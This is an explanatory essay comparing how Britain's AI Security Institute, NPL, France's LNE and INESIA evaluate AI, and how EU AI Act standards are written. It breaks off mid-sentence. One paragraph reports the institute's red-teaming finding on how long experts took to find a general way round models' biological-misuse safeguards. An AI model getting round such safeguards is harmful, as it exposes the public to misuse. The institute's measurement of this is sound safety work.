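The British government announced a taskforce on the newest AI models in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce and report to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Sunak was hosting an international summit on AI safety at the start of November, so Hogarth had a little over four months to assemble a team and produce work to present there. A week before the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

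Nobody in government seems to have published a comparison between a new body and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), so the reasons for passing over NPL have to be inferred from what the founders said about their own plans. In his first progress report in September 2023, Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government". He wrote that the science ministry had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He hired from AI companies and universities, and brought in outside groups such as ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. His advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

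Sunak argued that AI companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework". In June he had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Such access is easier for a prime minister to request than for a laboratory director.

These were good reasons to build a new team, but weaker reasons to keep it out of NPL. The United States set up its institute inside NIST the same month and still signed agreements with developers. Britain published results in May 2024, six months before the Americans, but it also had far more money. A direct line to the prime minister didn't guarantee the British institute access to models, either. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given it anything close to access before release.

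The May 2024 results covered five models, which the institute identified only by colours. By the end of 2025 it could describe trends in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, according to Greenberg in *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI*. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Whittlestone and Clark had called for this kind of measurement over time in 2021, and the institute did it without a metrology laboratory. In July 2026 the institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart.

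### What NPL does instead

NPL's researchers study how to estimate the uncertainty in a neural network's output. For example, a network might convert a sensor's voltage into a temperature. If the voltage is uncertain by 5 microvolts, and the network's answer changes by 0.1°C for each microvolt, the input contributes 0.5°C of uncertainty to the temperature.

The network adds some of its own, because training starts from random numbers and a second run would produce a slightly different network. One common way to estimate this part is to train several networks and compare them. If five networks give 1,000.3, 999.8, 1,000.9, 1,000.1 and 999.4°C, the standard deviation of their answers is 0.56°C. If the two sources are independent, they combine to

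√(0.5² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.75°C,

or about ±1.5°C for a 95% interval.

The interval is too narrow if the sensor is used in conditions missing from the training data. All five networks learned from the same examples, so they may all give the same wrong answer. The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot, since a paragraph of legal advice has no scale for calculating a standard deviation. Evaluators can do something similar when a model's answers come with confidence levels. About 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

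NPL also works on written standards. In 2022 it helped found the AI Standards Hub with BSI, the British standards body, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The Hub catalogues AI standards and helps organisations take part in writing them.

The government gave NPL a larger role on 29 January 2026, when it announced a Centre for AI Measurement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years from 1 April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the Centre as part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, and the contract's value is nearly all of that amount. The department awarded the contract without competition, saying that for technical reasons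 there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

AI assurance means checking AI systems and giving buyers, insurers or regulators evidence that they work safely. The Centre is supposed to speed up the creation of testing tools, support companies that develop assurance products, and research evaluation methods "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". This research overlaps with the AI Security Institute's work. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reports that the Centre will bring the institute together with ministries, regulators and companies, which leaves open how the two would divide the work if both wanted to develop the same test. Most of the Centre's remit is different, however, because it mainly helps others sell and carry out tests, while the AI Security Institute examines models.

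The contract sets modest targets. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year and hold or join at least three collaborative projects or industry events. The published targets do not require it to evaluate a particular model or to show that a new method predicts failures better than existing ones. By early December 2026, eight months into the contract, the Centre did not appear to have published any findings of its own.

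The closest thing to a statement of NPL's approach appeared shortly before the contract began. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting that NPL held in October 2025. In an article with the same title, Hoffmann, who heads NPL's data science and AI department, drew out five principles. Two of these are to judge a system by its intended purpose and the consequences if it fails, and to shift from measuring models to measuring their real-world effects.

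Both principles suit software that reads mammograms. They are less useful for a frontier model before release, because it has no single purpose and no users whose results anyone could study. An agency that follows them will notice harm once a model is in use, whereas the AI Security Institute tries to find out beforehand what the model could do.

The ministry also expects the Centre to help business. In NPL's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would "help speed up the adoption of AI", and NPL's chief executive promised "an independent national resource" that would support economic growth. An honest test can serve both aims when the product is good, but the Centre will have to publish results that slow adoption when it isn't.

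### How LNE reached 1,500 evaluations

LNE began evaluating AI in 2008, at the request of public authorities who wanted France to have its own ability to do so. It is a public establishment attached to the industry ministry and earns part of its income from services. Guillaume Avrin, then head of its AI evaluation department, told ActuIA in 2021 that LNE had carried out more than 950 evaluations and had about fifteen engineers and PhDs specialising in AI. By February 2025, LNE (2025) reported more than 1,500 evaluations. The average had therefore risen from roughly 75 a year up to 2021 to nearly 140 a year since.

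The totals are hard to compare with anyone else's because one project can contain many evaluations. LNE used three protocols to test a platform for analysing video and text, and seven companies took part. That project could count as one evaluation, three or 21.

Much of the early work resembled NIST's shared tasks, with French public bodies paying several research teams to solve the same problem. LNE ran evaluations for Quaero, a programme on the automatic analysis of speech, images and video with 32 French and German partners. It also scored the systems in a competition to recognise people in television programmes, which the defence procurement agency and the national research agency financed. In addition, it organised an international test of software that estimates whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

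### The ROSE challenge for weeding robots

In the ROSE challenge, LNE extended the method from recordings to machines in a field. The agriculture and ecology ministries supported the challenge as part of a plan to reduce pesticide use, and LNE ran the evaluations with Irstea, an agricultural research institute. Four teams built robots to weed rows of beans and maize. Each robot had to find the plants, tell weeds from crops, and destroy the weeds without harming the crops.

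The reference data were photographs taken from above the rows, on which people had marked every patch of crop and weed. Stéphane Jourdain, a division head at LNE, said in DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* that this sort of evaluation needs thousands of close-up pictures, and that an agronomist usually has to label them, which limits how many LNE can use.

A European competition that later used images from ROSE scored this step by intersection over union. If the agronomist marks 1,000 pixels as weed and a system marks 1,200, 800 of them correctly, the two areas together cover 1,000 + 1,200 − 800 = 1,400 pixels. The score is then 800 / 1,400, or 57%. Missing weeds and marking too much both lower the score.

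ROSE also included trials on real plots, covering every stage from detection to weeding, because a robot that recognises weeds in photographs may still fail to destroy them. If a plot has 200 weeds and the robot recognises 180 but destroys only 135, its overall success rate is 67.5%. The camera found 90% of the weeds, and the tool destroyed 75% of those. The team should therefore improve the tool first, which it couldn't have learned from the overall rate. A farmer would also want to know how many bean plants the robot destroyed.

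The ministries wanted to know how mature the technology was and how much the teams improved between rounds. Answering those questions does not amount to approving a robot for sale. Beans on one test site are also a small sample of French agriculture, and no team can repeat a field trial exactly because the weather and the weeds differ every year.

### Three platforms and a certificate

LNE's test platforms, known together as LE.IA, approach that problem in three ways.

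- Simulation runs the robot's software alone in a virtual world. LNE can vary the surroundings millions of times and repeat any scenario exactly, but the test ignores how long the real robot takes to process what it sees.
- Immersion, which opened in May 2024, puts the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen. Cameras track its movements and a digital copy makes the same movements in the simulated scene.
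- Action sends the robot over physical obstacles, in a climate chamber if necessary. Some of the modules, such as rough ground and valves to turn, follow NIST designs.

The later platforms are more realistic but cover fewer situations. Jourdain's example is a robot for a nursing home, where even a change to the stairs could alter the result. Describing the same difficulty to ActuIA, Avrin said that a person can pass a driving test in thirty minutes, but an autonomous vehicle has to cover thousands of kilometres before approval because nobody knows how large a test would be enough.

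These platforms are of little use for a language model that runs on its developer's servers. LNE's practice of testing from outside is more applicable. LNE gives a system inputs and scores the outputs without seeing the code. Avrin compared this to measuring hardness, which LNE does by experiment when it can't calculate hardness from a material's composition. A government tester with ordinary access to a chatbot tests it the same way.

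Since 2021 LNE has also certified the way companies develop AI. Its auditors check, for instance, whether a developer kept its training data separate from its test data. Jourdain said the certificate "doesn't imply that the AI is effective, safe, or ethical" and called it a starting point. Buyers could easily mistake the certificate for a judgment of the AI itself, since it carries the national testing laboratory's name.

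The working group that wrote the requirements included Thales, Michelin and Orange. It specified the results developers must achieve but not how to achieve them, so that the rules would not slow innovation. This approach is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but Thales was also among the industrial partners and customers of LNE that Avrin listed in the same interview, along with Airbus, Dassault and Facebook.

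### When the tested firm pays

LNE describes itself as a public agency "independent of any particular interest", and argues that its opinions are therefore sincere. But companies pay it for tests and may not return if it fails their products, so it has an incentive to pass them even though it is publicly owned.

How serious the conflict of interest is depends on the client. A buyer choosing between three surveillance cameras wants an accurate answer, so LNE has no commercial reason to favour any of them. In a research challenge, the client is usually a public funder, who may hope to see progress but has little reason to favour one team. The conflict is most serious when a seller commissions a test of its own product to impress customers. Jourdain said that LNE has both buyers and sellers as clients. Small companies can get a discount of around 20 to 40% through European public funding, so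 they are not the only ones paying for their tests.

Accreditation is the usual answer to this objection. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, which requires laboratories to keep commercial pressure from affecting their results and to look continually for risks to their impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products and processes, goes further by barring certifiers from consulting for clients on the things they certify and requiring that whoever decides to certify did not carry out the evaluation.

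The rule against consultancy matters here because LNE advertises help with defining metrics, adjusting evaluation plans and interpreting the EU's AI Act, as well as tests and certification. Jourdain distinguished diagnosing a fault, which LNE does, from telling the developer how to fix it, which it doesn't. LNE comes close to consultancy when a company asks it to help design an evaluation and then asks it for a certificate. An outside assessor would want to see that different people handled the two jobs.

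Accreditation covers only the activities that the accreditation body has examined, and in AI those are still few. In January 2026 UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited BSI to certify AI, which BMTA, an association of testing laboratories, called a world first. Tests of AI systems are harder to accredit than tests of steel. Jourdain pointed out in 2024 that standards define the test methods for most physical products, but that AI had no equivalent. An assessor can therefore check that a laboratory follows its own method carefully, but has little to compare the method with.

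The rules also leave two problems unsolved. First, the client chooses what to test. Clients usually want to know whether a product performs well, Jourdain said, and LNE can't insist on a safety test where the law doesn't require one. A company can therefore get an honest report on a robot's accuracy without anyone testing whether the robot is dangerous. Second, accreditation hinders publication, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to keep clients' information confidential. NIST's face recognition tests avoid both problems, because NIST chooses the test and entrants agree to publication.

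### An institute without a legal personality

France came to frontier testing later than Britain. The Paris think tank Institut Montaigne complained in a 2024 note, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, that France was falling behind, and proposed a national AI authority, starting with an evaluation centre. President Macron announced such a centre that May. Jourdain thought LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, would have it ready by the summer.

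France set up the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, a few days before it hosted the next international AI summit. INESIA brings together four existing bodies, LNE, Inria, ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency) and PEReN (a team of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads INESIA together with the industry ministry's enterprise directorate, as Indiplomacy reported.

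Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality, because the government created no new entity. That made it cheap and quick to set up, and the experts kept their posts. It also means INESIA can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, so a developer who wants a confidentiality agreement before handing over an unreleased model has to make it with one of the members or with the state.

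INESIA also has a wider remit than its British counterpart. Le Voyer said the institute would develop metrics and test protocols for all the systems that the AI Act regulates, from software that screens job applicants to general-purpose models, and help regulators apply the law. LNE's experience fits this remit well, since most regulated systems perform a specific task.

ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), a joint analysis of the cybersecurity risks of AI, came out a week after the launch. ANSSI led the work, the other three members contributed, and 19 foreign partners signed it. ANSSI presented it as a set of strategic recommendations on building and using AI systems safely, so it was not a test of any model. Inria also planned a public ranking of language models in French with LNE and others, partly using questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. Most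 benchmarks are in English, so this would fill a gap, but models may well have seen the published exam questions in training.

More recently, Inria started a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, with €13.5 million from the state's France 2030 investment plan, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that INESIA published its first results on 7 December 2026. INESIA had launched a little over 22 months earlier.

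### Which design works better

| | UK AI Security Institute | NPL | LNE | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of a ministry | State-owned company | Public establishment | None of its own |
| Main work on AI | Testing frontier models | Methods and assurance tools | Testing products and prototypes, certification | Coordinating its four members |
| Source of money for AI work | Government | Mainly government contracts | Public projects and clients | Members' budgets and public programmes |

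Britain's team published model results eleven months after Hogarth's appointment, about half the time INESIA took, although INESIA began with laboratories and specialists already in place. Those specialists already had other work, and four organisations with two lead agencies need time to reach agreement. Britain also had more money and political attention, so the legal form probably explains only part of the difference.

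Which institute has the more relevant skills depends on what is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruits from AI companies who know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model. For a medical device or a farm robot, LNE has many years of practice in choosing test data and tracing failures to their cause, which the British institute's work does not replace. INESIA could in principle combine both kinds of skill, with ANSSI's security specialists attacking a model while LNE designs the test protocol. NPL and the AI Security Institute could do the same under an agreement.

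Neither country can count on access to American models. *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported in September that the US government wanted to be the first to get new frontier models. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month but had received access late (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*). Britain has older relationships with the developers and produces results they find useful, which should help it get access as long as Washington doesn't object. France has a leading developer of its own, Mistral, and French institutes can download open-weight models from any country.

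Both new institutes are close to ministers. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it also announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A minister could make that change because the institute was part of the ministry. In France, the enterprise directorate, one of INESIA's two leaders, exists to promote French business, and the law requires LNE both to protect consumers and to make national industry more competitive. But LNE and Inria have their own legal identities and management, so they could go on publishing research if the government lost interest in INESIA.

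The British institute doesn't sell tests to the companies it examines, so it avoids the conflict of interest that fees create for LNE. But it depends on those companies for access to their models, and a developer that dislikes a report can be slower to share the next model. No accreditation standard addresses this pressure, because the standards are written for clients who want the test.

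## Written standards for the European Union's AI Act

LNE usually follows a written standard when it tests a physical product, but in 2024 it had no equivalent for AI systems. That year the European Union passed the AI Act, which relies on such standards. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act doesn't specify that level and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies.

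### How a committee's document gains legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated general requirements and left the details to harmonised standards. Private organisations write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

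1. The Commission sends a request to one or more European standards organisations. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, which could have refused.
2. A technical committee drafts the standard. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies such as France's AFNOR send experts to its working groups.
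3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. They normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and covers the law's requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the companies' systems meet the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies. Following standards matters more for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, because developers may assess these systems themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute.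 Otherwise an outside body has to assess them.

The EU's Court of Justice has relied on this legal effect in two rulings. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone under a Dublin youth centre, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety standards, it held that the public has a right to see them.

The Commission can't dictate a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the documents fitted together. If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though as of February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

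### Why an international standard wasn't enough

JTC 21 may adopt standards written by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose standards are meant for use anywhere. Many national standards bodies belong to both committees. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35.

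The Commission allows the use of an international standard only where it fits the Act, and it rejected the best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission considered whether this standard could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but concluded that the two documents define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A bank might manage risk well in ISO's sense by limiting the money it loses through its credit software, even if the software wrongly turned down thousands of people. The harm to those people would count only under the Act's definition.

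### One finished standard out of ten areas

The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The two organisations missed that deadline too. By October they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

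The request covers ten areas. The table gives the latest recorded stage of the main document for each; "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Area | Main document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
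| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Draft, no dated stage |
| Robustness | Planned within the prEN 18229 framework | No dated stage |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

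The finished standard, EN 18286, sets out how companies should organise and document their work on AI, so it has much in common with LNE's certification of development processes. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as in force from 14 October, but it gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked the standard "Not Harmonized" after the national bodies had voted. The Commission doesn't appear to have cited it by early December 2026, so companies had no AI Act standard that gave them the presumption.

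EN 18286 took about eight months from the start of enquiry to adoption. If the drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 take as long, they will be ready around January 2027. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the cybersecurity standard, gives a similar date of 12 January. The Commission's request expires at the end of February, so the areas that were further behind in the summer have little time left.

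The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but companies would have had almost no written standards to follow by then, so the EU postponed the rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in eight listed categories, such as hiring and policing (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

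In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's burden on companies, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only bought itself time. She is right that the requirements for the eight categories stayed the same, but the standards most obviously lacked time. If most of them appear in early 2027, the Commission and the companies will share around ten months to review the texts, cite them and put them into practice, which is possible but tight.

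### What an accuracy test would have to show

The Commission asked for an accuracy standard that makes developers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their own metrics and levels. It defined accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with the share of correct answers.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. Screening software picks 80 applicants, of whom 60 are suitable.

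- Share of all decisions that are correct: (60 + 880) / 1,000 = 94%
- Share of those picked who are suitable (precision): 60 / 80 = 75%
- Share of suitable applicants picked (recall): 60 / 100 = 60%

All three figures are correct, and a seller would probably prefer to advertise the first, but software that rejected everybody would score 90% on it. An applicant cares most about recall, and an employer with limited time for interviews may care more about precision. The figures also depend on who decided which applicants were suitable. If the reference data come from past recruiters' decisions, the software scores higher when it repeats their mistakes.

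Neither the Act nor the request gives a minimum score. The abstract of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, without being specific to any sector. A standard that covers both tumour detection and exam marking could hardly set the same minimum score for both. The request does allow metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", and JTC 21 has a separate draft on evaluating computer vision.

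European toy safety rules, by contrast, set a threshold. A toy for children under three fails if a part of it fits entirely into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, roughly the size of a small child's throat. Any laboratory can buy the cylinder and get the same result. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards similarly calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard that lets the developer choose both the metric and the acceptable level will have trouble meeting these criteria unless it explains in some detail how to justify the choice.

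Declared levels are still useful without a pass mark. A buyer or regulator can test a system with a declared recall of 60% and find that it achieves 45%. To do this, they need to know what data and settings the developer used and how uncertain the figure is.

### Robustness, bias and the general testing standards

A robust system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. For neural networks, SC 42 has published the ISO/IEC 24029 series, part of which deals with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. A typical property to prove is that small changes to an image x never alter the network's answer f:

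f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

If the brightness of each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can go up or down by at most two steps, each pixel has five possible values and there are 5^10,000 possible images. Testing a million of them may reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A proof can, because it covers every possible image. The result might be that the property holds for 96 of 100 test images when the brightness limit, ε, is 2. Somebody still has to decide whether 2 is the right limit and whether 96 is enough.

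This covers only a small part of what the Act requires, which includes resilience to faults in the system and to errors that arise when it interacts with people. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because there is no obvious way to measure how much one question differs from another.

A separate draft, prEN 18283, is to set out concepts, measures and requirements for bias. Testers can already choose among many measures of bias, and their choice can determine the result. Suppose the 1,000 applicants were 500 men, of whom 60 were suitable, and 500 women, of whom 40 were suitable.

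| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the software | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Suitable applicants picked | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The software does worse for women on both measures here, and correcting one wouldn't necessarily correct the other. If it picked every suitable applicant and nobody else, it would treat suitable men and women identically but pick 12% of all the men and 8% of all the women. The AI Act sets no threshold for such a difference, but American employment regulators have a rule of thumb from 1978 that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The software would fail that test even if it made no mistakes, because 8% is only two-thirds of 12%.

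With 1,000 applicants, the 17-point gap between 67% and 50% has a 95% interval of about ±20 percentage points, so the test couldn't show that the software treats suitable women worse. A bias standard that required only the gap, without its uncertainty, would lead to both false alarms and false reassurance.

SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119 series, which was still in development in July 2026 according to Portail Qualité, is more general. It adapts existing software testing standards to AI, and its planned parts include an overview, verification and validation, red-teaming and the assessment of systems that generate text. Under those software standards, a tester identifies the risks, designs tests for them, sets the pass mark beforehand in the test plan, and records the results. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the standard and reach opposite verdicts on the same system, though they would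 have to document why.

Metrology institutes could supply some of what is missing. The Act requires the Commission to work with "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. VSL's *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, a note from the Dutch metrology institute on an AI standards summit, reports that people there kept asking how to know when an AI system is good enough, and answers that this takes measurement, testing and continuing evaluation. That is sensible, but measurement can only show a hospital that, say, a program misses 4% of tumours. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the alternative and on who bears the harm.

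### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Commission's 2025 request concerns only high-risk systems, so the ten standards won't specify how to test a frontier model. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added these rules after the Commission proposed the law in 2021.

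Harmonised standards were a poor fit for general-purpose AI models. Companies apply the high-risk requirements in light of a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, too soon for a standards committee to finish its work. The Commission also wants standards to reflect accepted good practice, which it distinguishes in its request from research "still in an experimental stage", and much of the testing of frontier models is at that stage.

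The EU therefore used a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in under a year with help from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers sign the code voluntarily. Until there is a harmonised standard, they can rely on the code to show that they comply, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

The code's safety rules apply to the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models and manage severe risks, but they decide what level of risk is acceptable. Much of the text covers how companies organise this work. Commitment 8, for example, requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The wording was unclear enough that the Commission published a legal study of this one commitment in October 2026 (European Commission, *Risk responsibility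 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The study sets out priorities and a detailed checklist, the sort of detail a standard would normally contain.

Some standards work is relevant to general-purpose models. In July 2026 SC 42 was drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output, in addition to the part of the 42119 series that covers text. None of the major JTC 21 projects on Luxembourg's list was specifically about general-purpose models.

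### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

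The two counts are hard to reconcile because outsiders can't check either one. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures. A consultant may have a client the other experts don't know about. A headcount is also only a rough measure of influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may send a volunteer to a few.

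To compensate, EU law provides funding for four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they get about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. They can send experts to any working group but are observers in the technical committees, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). Only the national bodies can vote. Even so, the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and consumer experts sit in every working group.

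The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who have built such systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that these rules would exclude anyone working for an AI provider and so deprive the committee of much-needed expertise.

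That is a good argument for letting developers take part, but not for keeping their affiliations secret. The Commission could have them declare their employers and clients without excluding anybody. It gave commercial reasons for keeping minutes and drafts closed, since CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards.

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the suspicion that companies kept numerical thresholds out of the standards. There are honest reasons for leaving thresholds out, but companies also have an interest in doing so. Public minutes would show who argued for what. They would help a committee that had acted properly to allay suspicion, just as an explanation of the seeds used for NIST's elliptic curves would have helped NIST.

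The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and judged that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

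### Shortcuts and zero drafts

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, it could skip the formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next edition.

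Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. The objection is strong because most outsiders first see a draft at the enquiry. If their comments are held until the second edition, companies will already have built their procedures around the first. EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, went through a formal vote anyway.

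The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in December that the Commission had also agreed to assess drafts before the enquiry. This should save more time with less harm to consensus, since a committee can still fix flaws the Commission finds at that stage.

A 2026 proposal would replace the EU's entire regulation on standards. Writing for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* as a step towards a system better suited to software. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and they will probably do so too late for it to affect the first AI standards.

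NIST tried to speed up the start of the process instead. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which it writes after collecting suggestions from anyone interested. It then offers the drafts to private standards bodies, whose committees can change them freely before voting. The pilot's first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and testing of AI systems.

JTC 21's history suggests that drafting is the right stage to shorten. Nearly two and a half years after the first request, six drafts still weren't ready for the enquiry, so writing them had taken far longer than any vote. A metrology institute can also collect comments from people who could never spend years on a committee.

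The disadvantage is that whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final one, and NIST belongs to a department that wants American dominance in international AI standards. A zero draft on testing could help JTC 21 with methods and vocabulary, but it would also need the same check against the Act that ISO/IEC 42001 failed.

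## Comparing measurements between countries, and China's own programme

Two laboratories can follow the same written standard and still get different results. Metrology institutes check for this by measuring the same object and comparing their measurements. A good record helps their certificates gain acceptance abroad. Government AI institutes have begun to compare results too, though much less strictly. China doesn't belong to their network, and in May 2026 it announced its own plan for AI metrology.

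### How a certificate becomes acceptable abroad

Manufacturers that had paid for a calibration at home used to risk paying for another abroad, because foreign authorities had little reason to trust the first laboratory. In October 1999, the directors of metrology institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement to end this duplication. Institutes from about a hundred countries and economies now take part, including NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM).

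Recognition covers one kind of measurement at a time. An institute that wants other countries to accept its calibrations of mass has to take part in comparisons, run a quality system that outsiders review, and defend its claimed uncertainty to experts from other institutes. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) then lists the claim in a public database.

The most important of these exercises are called key comparisons.

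1. The participants agree on a protocol, and one of them, the pilot laboratory, chooses a stable object such as a steel weight.
2. The object travels from one laboratory to the next. Each measures it without knowing the others' results and sends the pilot a value with an itemised uncertainty.
3. The pilot calculates a reference value, often an average that gives more weight to the laboratories with the smallest uncertainties.
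4. The participants publish how far each named laboratory was from the reference value.

If a result looks odd, the pilot may ask the laboratory to check its arithmetic. The pilot must not say whether the value was too high or too low, or by how much, because the laboratory could then adjust its answer to fit.

A common way to judge agreement is the score

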